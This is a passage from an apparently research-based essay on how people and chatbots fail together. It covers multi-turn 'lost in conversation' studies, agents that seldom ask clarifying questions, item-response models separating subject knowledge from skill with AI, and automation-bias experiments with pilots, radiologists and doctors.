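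Models scored 39% lower on average when the information arrived over several messages than when they got the original task. They scored only about 5% lower on the bullet-point version, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Missing information can't explain it either, because the simulated user had provided every piece by the end of every failed conversation.

Models seem to go wrong by answering too early. A model told only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 will answer three hours. When it is told about the melting, it should start again and arrive at five, but models often kept relying on their earlier attempts and assumptions. Splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause problems for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The same two models did not have this problem when they translated a document that arrived a few sentences at a time, probably because later sentences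 seldom change how the earlier ones should read.

Laban and colleagues also tried to separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. For each task, they defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the ten scores (roughly, the model's score on a good run) and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the divided version, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They concluded that the models could still do most of the tasks but were much more erratic.

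Aptitude and unreliability don't separate these losses as cleanly as their names suggest. Four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers, so by the usual way of calculating percentiles, two right answers in ten runs are enough for a perfect aptitude score. If a model went from ten right answers to three, its aptitude score would stay perfect and the whole decline would count as unreliability. The finding does show that the models usually still had the necessary knowledge. But a person who has one conversation can't pick the best of ten, so the drop in the average score matters more to them.

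### Do newer models still get lost?

Models do worse on divided tasks, though some much less so than others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran these tasks on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o 19.3. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used only the tasks with right and wrong answers in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, and found a far larger drop for GPT-5.2, from over 90% to 48.5%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that current models also sometimes treat a requirement as still in force after the user has withdrawn it.

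Li and colleagues also replayed conversations. They kept every message from the simulated user, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes. In those cases the user's messages were good enough for the model to succeed, and its own earlier replies had apparently misled it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) also provides evidence that seeing the earlier replies does harm beyond that caused by splitting the task.

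However, blanking the replies also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, and the average gain over all six kinds of task was under three points. Some of the original failures would probably have succeeded on a second try anyway, because the models are so erratic. The method also assumes that the user would have typed the same messages whatever the model replied, which a real person might not have done.

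Most of these tasks involve writing code or doing sums. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same design to an information task, in which a system searches a collection of documents and combines facts from several of them. They divided 750 questions into clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. Scores fell by 11.7% on average, much less than in the original experiment. Good runs were only 1.9 points worse, but the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost less than a point on average, so a large drop is not inevitable.

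In the bullet-point comparison, averaged over the seven search methods, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over several messages then raised them by 0.6. That small gain combines two opposing effects. Several messages meant several searches, which found documents that a single search had missed, but the models were worse at putting the evidence together. Even when the search had found every necessary document in both versions, the version spread over several messages scored 11.6 points lower. The rewording lowered scores most with the simplest keyword search, and only a little with methods that first used a language model to pick out names or key terms. A user whose phrasing happens to work badly with the search software may therefore get a bad answer even though the question was complete and the language model could have answered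 it.

All these experiments use simulated users. Laban and colleagues think their conversations were easier than real ones because the simulated user never gave up and eventually supplied everything. But the simulated user also revealed one fact per message, which few people do, and Laban and colleagues accept that this may be unfair to the models. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. But the follow-up questions may be harder, so we can't attribute the drop to the conversation alone.

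### When the model could have asked

In the divided tasks, the model receives the missing facts whether or not it asks for them. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when search agents, which are AI systems that search the web in several steps before answering, can get the missing facts only by asking. Each of its 210 questions describes something obscure, using only features that it shares with something well known. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile while the other side tries to stop it in the air. This sounds like baseball, but the intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game in which players strike a puck with a long, whip-like rod and defenders block it with wooden boards.

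The agent could search, ask a yes-or-no question of a simulated user who knew the distinguishing details, or give its answer. The researchers told the agent that its first understanding was probably incomplete and that it should gather evidence before answering. GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, with 13.7% of its answers right. When the researchers gave the models the missing details from the start, GPT-5 scored 67.9% and o3 did best, with 71.5%.

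Searching did not make up for the missing details, and GPT-5 got only 9.5% right when it could search but not ask. It got 25.2% right when it could ask but not search, which was higher than its score when it could do both, perhaps because it tended to search when it should have asked. In a smaller test with 50 questions, GPT-5 scored 20% when it chose how often to ask and 40% when the researchers made it ask at least eight times.

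Deng and colleagues also sorted the failures of three models by cause:

| | Answered after little or no asking | Asked and searched, but settled on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 70.5% | 17.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 23.4% | 67.6% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 1.0% | 87.8% |

Most of the remaining failures involved questions that the simulated user could not answer. GPT-5 mainly failed to ask, while the other two mainly asked about the wrong things. In one attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions and ran three searches, all about hockey features such as sticks and ice, and then answered "ice hockey" with 75% confidence. Asking more questions does not solve this, since GPT-4o-mini used about three-quarters of its turns to ask something and still got only 7.1% right.

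The scores are very low partly because of the study's design. Deng and colleagues rewrote any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking, and a real person trying to remember Hornussen would probably mention the puck. Also, none of the 17 models is from 2026. Still, the gap between 13.7% and about 70% shows that these models could often use the missing facts when they had them but seldom got them by asking.

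### Who should have filled the gap?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from results like these. Liu and colleagues argue that models get lost because users and models misunderstand each other, and that the models are able enough. They express this as a sum over everything the user might have meant:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The first factor on the right is how well the model carries out a request once it knows what the user wants, and the second is how well it can infer this from the conversation. Liu and colleagues think the first stays much the same in a long conversation and the second collapses. If the user leaves out a requirement, "the missing information bits are simply absent", and no amount of reasoning will recover them. The model then assumes the user wants what an average user would. Liu and colleagues call this guess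 rational, because developers train models to be helpful and tend to penalise evasive replies. On this view, a larger model will only get better at guessing what the average user means.

Part of this argument is right, since nobody can deduce from "my calf is sore" that the speaker had an operation three weeks ago. But it doesn't fit the divided tasks well, because in those the user had supplied everything by the end. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues added a second model that reads the conversation, follows a few general rules, and rewrites what the user has said as one complete request. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriter could hardly have restored requirements that the user had never mentioned, so much of the lost performance must have come from how the model handled information it already had.

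The argument also depends on the model having to answer immediately, but the model could ask for the missing facts first. Liu and colleagues reply that people expect an immediate, provisional answer and dislike being asked several questions. That is a reasonable point about what users want, but in making it they concede that the model could have asked. Developers can also train models to wait for the information they need. Li et al. (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded a model both for correct answers and for declining to answer while information was missing. Its score on divided tasks rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

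Laban and colleagues put the responsibility on developers and call on them to make models reliable over several messages. They advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This can help a person whose facts are scattered over six messages, but not someone like the man with the sore calf, who needs the model to ask him questions.

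More data will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides can agree on every fact in a transcript and still disagree about who failed. Suppose someone sends the description of Hornussen to a chatbot and it answers "baseball". Baseball fits every word of the description, and most people who wrote it would probably mean baseball. If the model only has to give the most likely answer to the message it received, the user caused the failure by leaving out the puck. But if it has to check whenever two answers fit, the model made an error and the user did nothing wrong. Deng and colleagues adopt the second standard, which is fair given their instructions to the agents. An ordinary chatbot usually has no such instructions, so whoever labels the transcript has to choose a standard.

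One reasonable standard weighs the burden of answering a question against the harm from a mistake. Suppose a guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong answer causes the user harm *L*, and answering the model's question would settle the matter but impose a burden *c*. The model should then ask whenever (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. If 95% of people who describe such a sport mean baseball, and a wrong answer wastes a minute, guessing wastes three seconds on average, so a question that takes 20 seconds to answer isn't worth asking. If 95% of people with a sore calf have pulled a muscle, the guess is just as likely to be right, but the other 5% may have a condition that could kill them, so a 20-second question is well worth asking.

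To apply the rule, someone still has to decide how bad each mistake is and how many questions users should have to answer. A medical regulator and a company worried about losing impatient customers might choose different values. Once those values are set, people can label transcripts consistently. An omission counts as a model error if the model failed to ask a question that was worth asking and would have brought out the missing fact. It counts as a prompting failure alone if the model asked and the user still withheld the fact, or if no sensible question would have uncovered it. The Oxford participant who kept some symptoms secret to test the chatbot would then be responsible for the gap only if the chatbot had asked about them or had no good reason to ask.

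## Is skill at using AI separate from knowing the subject?

Two people can put the same problem to the same chatbot and end up with different answers. One may know more about the subject, so she mentions the facts that matter and notices when a reply is wrong. Or she may be better at using chatbots. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test the same people with and without a model.

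### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides data of this kind. It contains 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot. The questions come from MMLU, a set that developers commonly use to test models. The main results come from a study with 650 participants. Each person worked on one subject with one model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. Half, chosen at random, also had to try each of the nine alone before they could chat. The researchers blocked copying and pasting because someone with a question of their own usually has no finished text to paste.

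For the AI-alone baseline, each model received every question 50 times, complete with the answer options. These are the results for three of the five sets of questions (the ranges cover people who tried the question first and people who went straight to the chatbot):

| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-school maths, GPT-4o** | 41% | 85% | 70–73% |
| **High-school maths, Llama** | 45% | 64% | 62–64% |
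| **Physics, GPT-4o** | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| **Physics, Llama** | 46% | 62% | 67–73% |
| **Moral reasoning, GPT-4o** | 73% | 72% | 78–79% |
| **Moral reasoning, Llama** | 79% | 49% | 72–74% |

In maths and physics, people did much better with GPT-4o than without it, but not as well as GPT-4o alone. With Llama, they did about as well as Llama alone or slightly better. Over all five sets, GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone. But GPT-4o's users scored only 9 points higher than Llama's users if they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points higher if they tried the question first.

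The AI-alone score also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with the model's help. Across questions, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It would have been around 0.9 if users had simply submitted the model's answers to the full questions. Even a formula that combined the user-alone and AI-alone scores reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

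Chang and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. The first is that users make questions more ambiguous. The researchers examined over 300 conversations in which a user got a question wrong with GPT-4o, even though the model alone had answered it correctly all 50 times. The model gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out a figure from a maths problem. So in about a third of these failures, the user had the right answer on the screen and chose another. In the Oxford study, at least half of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The share may be lower here because users can copy a single answer to an exam question instead of having to pick one from a list of possible illnesses.

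The second effect is that users catch some of the model's mistakes. Some users correctly answered questions that the model alone almost never got right. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the user's wording or follow-up questions had apparently helped. In the others, the user chose the right answer although the model never gave it. Some of those were surely lucky guesses, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and the researchers looked only at conversations where the user ended up with the right answer. Llama makes more mistakes than GPT-4o, so its users have more mistakes to catch and fewer correct answers to lose, which would explain why the gap between the models shrinks.

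Chang and colleagues also tried to predict people's results with a simulated user. Like the simulated patients in the Oxford study, it did far better than real people at first. After the researchers trained it on conversations about 237 of the questions, its scores on the other 159 correlated with real users' scores at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama, up from about 0.4. But with Llama, the model's own score on the full question predicted users' results almost as well (0.61), so the simulated user added little.

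### Separating the person from the question

These averages don't show whether some people are better than others at using a chatbot. Raw scores can't show it either, because participants answered different questions. Someone who got six hard questions right may be more able than someone who got seven easy ones right.

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by giving each question a difficulty, *b*, and each person an ability, *θ*, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

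P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A common extension, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes, gives each question a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people.

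Nobody knows the participants' abilities or the questions' difficulty beforehand, so a computer estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It rates a question as harder if even strong participants miss it, and a participant as stronger if they get hard questions right. A Bayesian version also starts with an assumption about how widely abilities vary, which keeps the estimate for someone who has answered only a few questions close to the average unless their answers are strong evidence against it.

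Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, had already used item response theory to study how people see AI teammates. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used it to give each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call the first *θ* and the second *κ* (kappa). With *m* for the help that a particular model gives everybody, a simple model of this kind is:

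- Alone: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))
- With AI: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(κ + m − b))

Suppose that Ana and Ben, who are invented, face a question of difficulty 1 with a model whose help is worth 1:

| | Ability alone (θ) | Ability with AI (κ) | Chance alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| **Ben** | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

Ana is better at the subject, but Ben gets so much more out of the chatbot that he overtakes her. If there were only one ability, *κ* would equal *θ* and Ana would always stay ahead, with a 73% chance to Ben's 50% when both use the chatbot. Researchers can therefore fit both versions to real answers and check which predicts better.

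### Two abilities, but how different?

Riedl and Weidmann fitted their model to answers from 667 people. The data appear to be ChatBench's, since the AI models, the subjects and the procedure are the same. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama raised it by 23. People with low ability gained most, though those with high ability still did best overall.

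The gains are larger than those in ChatBench's raw scores. With the five sets of questions weighted equally, people scored about 20 points higher with GPT-4o than without it, and about 10 points higher with Llama. The formula may explain part of the difference. One unit of help raises a 50% chance of answering correctly to 73%, but an 88% chance only to 95%. A gain estimated for a question of medium difficulty will therefore be larger than the average gain over easy and hard questions.

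Whether people using AI do better than the AI alone also depends on how the AI is tested. Northeastern University's article about the study, *Want to get better at using AI?*, gives scores of 71% for GPT alone and 39% for Llama. These figures match ChatBench's results when the models had to reply with a single letter. When they could answer freely, as chatbots normally do, they averaged about 85% and 60%. People using GPT-4o averaged about 75%, so they show complementarity only against the single-letter baseline. The free answers make the fairer comparison, and Chang and colleagues found that they came much closer to what users achieved.

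Riedl and Rosas present evidence that the two abilities differ. The two-ability version predicted answers better by 50.9 (standard error 10.2) on a standard measure, the expected log predictive density. A difference of five standard errors is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small per answer. If all 667 people gave the planned twelve answers, the two-ability version gave the answers people actually chose a probability only about 0.6% higher on average, such as 60.4% instead of 60%. Single answers are always hard to predict, so this small gain doesn't mean that the abilities are nearly the same. But the test shows only that they aren't identical, and they could still be closely correlated, as height and weight are.

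Riedl says in the Northeastern article that "High-skilled people remain high-skilled with AI", so cases like Ana and Ben's, in which the weaker person overtakes the stronger one, may be fairly rare.

The estimates for individuals must also be rough. A participant who went straight to the chatbot answered only three questions alone, which is very little evidence for estimating ability. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry about using the method to rank AI models, because benchmark data often differ from the data from human tests. ChatBench avoids that problem because its test-takers are people.

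### Is it perspective-taking?

A person's *κ* covers everything that affects their score with the chatbot, including how they ask, whether they notice mistakes and how hard they try. Riedl and Weidmann found that it is linked to *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else knows and how they see things. People who were better at this performed better when working with AI, but not when working alone. The same person also got better responses from the AI at moments when they did more perspective-taking.

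In the Northeastern article's examples, some participants opened with "Help me answer this question" but did not include the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old. Riedl concludes that there is "no special AI skill", only the same soft skills that help people work with each other. On this view, success with AI depends on something other than knowing the subject, and it has little to do with technical knowledge of AI.

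These examples also show a weakness in the argument. ChatBench recorded people's answers, their confidence and their conversations, and Chang and colleagues describe no test of social skills. The scores for perspective-taking must therefore come from what people typed. But a message that leaves out the question is also a bad prompt, so the finding may partly restate that complete prompts get better answers. That would also explain why the scores don't predict how people do alone, when they have no chatbot to prompt. Testing participants' perspective-taking separately, before they saw the chatbot, would avoid this problem.

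Riedl and Rosas go further and report that people with no perspective-taking got no benefit from AI. They estimate the benefit at −0.07, but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70. For comparison, they estimate people's gain on questions the AI could not solve alone at 0.80. The data are therefore compatible with people with no perspective-taking gaining nearly that much, or being worse off with AI.

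Riedl and Rosas found that the people who gained most on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on those it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. This is part of their case that people do more than copy the AI's answers. The correlation is good evidence for a fairly general ability, at least within one set of exam questions, but it is weaker evidence against copying. Chang and colleagues found that a model can fail a question nearly every time when tested alone and still give a user the right answer in conversation, which the user may simply copy. If Riedl and Rosas used the single-letter scores to decide which questions the AI could not solve, their list would also include questions that the model can answer when it writes out its reasoning.

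None of this shows that teaching perspective-taking would help. People who explain themselves well to a chatbot may also be more patient or write better English, and a short course would change neither. The moment-to-moment result partly weakens this objection, because a person's patience and English hardly change from one question to the next. But the questions do change, and people may explain more when they already half understand the problem. To find out whether teaching helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to training and compare their later results with everyone else's.

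### Would the skill carry over?

Each ChatBench participant used one model for one subject, so the data can't show whether someone who works well with GPT-4o would also work well with Llama, or whether skill at using a chatbot for maths would carry over to a legal question. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge part of this problem when they note that having a single AI partner per person makes it impossible to separate the person's general skill from how well that person and that model suit each other. Supplying context unprompted would also probably be less of an advantage with a model that asks for whatever is missing.

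No independent team seems to have replicated the two-ability result. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) comes closest to supporting it. In that study, 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, spent three days learning about large language models. Some, chosen at random, could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT users did better on average in the final exam. Their gains depended on what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write good prompts and to filter and check the replies. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict the gains.

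However, the students rated this competence themselves in a survey, and the subject they were learning was language models. Students who are confident about using language models may already know something useful about how they work, which makes it hard to separate skill with AI from knowledge of the subject. The exam also measured what students had learned, while Riedl and Weidmann measured what people could answer while using the AI.

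*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found that how people talk to an AI is related to how well they do without it. Participants solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with help from GPT-5.5, which the researchers had given the best next move, and then solved similar puzzles alone. Those who thought aloud to the assistant tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked it directly for a solution tended to do worse (−0.22).

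Thinking aloud may help people learn, but people who already understand the position also have more thoughts to share. The researchers had only a few rough measures of how well people played before the AI joined in. Any measure of AI skill taken from transcripts raises the same doubt, because a good message may reflect knowledge of the subject. Riedl and Weidmann found that perspective-taking did not predict solo success, which counts against subject knowledge as the explanation in their study, although many of their solo scores are based on very few answers.

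Real conversations pose a further problem for these models, since two users seldom ask exactly the same question and its difficulty is therefore hard to estimate. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) gets around this in a study of programming sessions by predicting the difficulty from properties of the task and the ability from the user's behaviour:

P(success) = σ(ability score from behaviour − difficulty score from task)

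Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before. With this model, we can compare people who never attempted the same task. But "ability" then means whichever behaviours go with success, and these may include signs of programming expertise. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out more generally that no purely statistical procedure can establish whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Using AI well may also take more than one skill. A person can be good at getting a chatbot to do what they want and bad at judging the result. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) argues that this is common in creative work, where people learn how to get the output they want but not necessarily how to tell whether it is original. Skill at asking may carry over from one subject to another, but checking an answer often takes knowledge of the subject. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated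 Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that support this point about checking. In one, on lending decisions, people who knew the field were better at matching their trust in the AI to how reliable it was. In the other, people who lacked the knowledge to check the AI's answers tended to follow its explanations indiscriminately.

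## When people accept a wrong answer, is the error theirs or the model's?

People sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice even when they have the training and information to reject it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other available evidence. It can cause a *commission error*, in which people do what the system wrongly recommends, or an *omission error*, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The man with the sore calf came close to an omission error when the chatbot didn't warn him about a possible clot and he left the hospital leaflet in the drawer.

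### The flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both errors with a simple flight simulator. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events in all. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six others, though the correct information was on the screen each time.

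Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, gives the average results:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary events handled correctly (of 88)** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| **Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6)** | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| **Wrong instructions followed (of 6)** | 3.92 | no instructions |
| **Correct responses overall (of 100)** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

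Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Neither group got a prompt on these events, so the difference comes from having had the aid the rest of the time. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid gave five more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it. They gave about 11 more on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where the aid failed. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the students without the aid outperformed the others, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

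The students thought the aid was sometimes wrong. They guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types. Skitka's explanation is that people use such aids to save mental effort. If so, the saved effort did not go into the joystick task, on which the two groups did about equally well.

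In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor an order to verify every instruction made a measurable difference. Explaining the two errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many events.

Professional pilots made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine. They evidently knew the right rule, because they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

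### Planting the errors

In everyday use, it is hard to tell whether an AI caused a person's mistake, because AI systems often go wrong on difficult cases, which people might have got wrong anyway. Researchers can measure the AI's effect by planting errors in the advice, deciding at random who sees them, and comparing the results with those of people who work on the same cases without advice.

The last group, people without advice, is needed to measure how much harm wrong advice does. Suppose that people get 60% of cases right alone, 90% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice (these figures are invented). The two groups with advice differ by 45 points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 15. The other 30 points are the gain from correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that included this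 baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a well-known medical study, has no such baseline. In it, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

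| | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study included only five radiologists at that level, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not tested the radiologists without AI. The table therefore can't show how much of the drop came from wrong suggestions misleading the radiologists and how much came from losing the help of correct ones.

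A small study from July 2026 has the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked, although it used a commercial AI tool's own mistakes instead of planted ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen and colleagues had ten people read mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. On 14 cancer cases the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These misses are omission errors. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked slightly less closely at these images when they had the tool.

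The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On cancer-free mammograms that the tool wrongly flagged, readers correctly ruled out cancer 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. The tool attached a score to each warning, and in one example from the study the scores were 10% and 35%. Scores that low may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious. Every reader worked without AI first, so some of these changes could come from practice or the order of the sessions.

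Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to look at GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

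If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger among the doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted it. But this trial also had no group without advice, so the 28 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

### What makes wrong advice convincing

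A chatbot explains its answers in fluent prose, whereas a simulated cockpit aid gives short instructions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* says that such prose plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Experiments that vary how the advice looks partly answer this question.

Even the label on advice can affect whether people follow it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people studied another player's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant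 effect.

The format of an answer may matter even more. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The researchers left the model's own errors in. This is how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model:

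| Format | Average length | Wrong diagnoses matched |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis with little or no explanation** | 63 words | 25–31% |
| **Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning** | 189 words | 30% |
| **Five possible diagnoses, most likely first** | 209 words | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw a list of alternatives were the most likely to end up with the model's wrong first choice, although one might expect such a list to encourage doubt. The figures are rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, these were not all the same cases, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. Only the group that saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the control group, by 12.2 points. Part of that gain may have come from the model being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

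In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how confident people are in a language model's answers. Researchers can calculate the model's own confidence in an answer from the probabilities it works with, but users normally see only the text. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On average, they overestimated it, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did.

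In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the tone matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging the answers on both measures.

How much people overestimated the models depends on which questions they saw. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the model's confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who roughly knew a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on this set. However, the choice of questions does not explain why longer answers were more convincing.

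Length did not have the same effect on the radiologists. The step-by-step explanations were three times as long as the diagnoses alone, but the radiologists made the same errors as the model about equally often with either. They may have known enough to check the extra text for mistakes, while most people in the other study did not and may have taken length as a sign of competence.

Matching the tone to the model's confidence also helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest ones. A chatbot that expressed its confidence faithfully would therefore still sound too sure on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

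In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found a chatbot's false answers more credible when it was more conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the researchers told 477 people they were testing a new health assistant. The chatbot then gave all of them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

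Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could verify the answer. Some couldn't, and some saw only a small warning icon. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them had to click it. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half of those with a choice did. People who choose to check an answer may have doubted it already, so the compulsory button is a better test of whether checking itself makes people more sceptical.

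### Learning from the AI's mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more careful after seeing an AI fail, especially at something easy. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

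People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25). These participants mostly did not take a failure on a three-box diagram as a warning about everything else the tool does, though one might expect them to.

Participants also adjusted their bids little to the number of failures. A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average if the tool succeeds 90% of the time, 35 cents at 70%, and 25 cents at 50%. The value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst tools, but the bids fell by only six, so participants undervalued the best tool by far more than the worst. However, they had to write their own prompts for the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own ability. They also didn't see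 the results of their prompts until the end, so the experiment can't show how people learn from failures in their own work.

### Dividing up an accepted error

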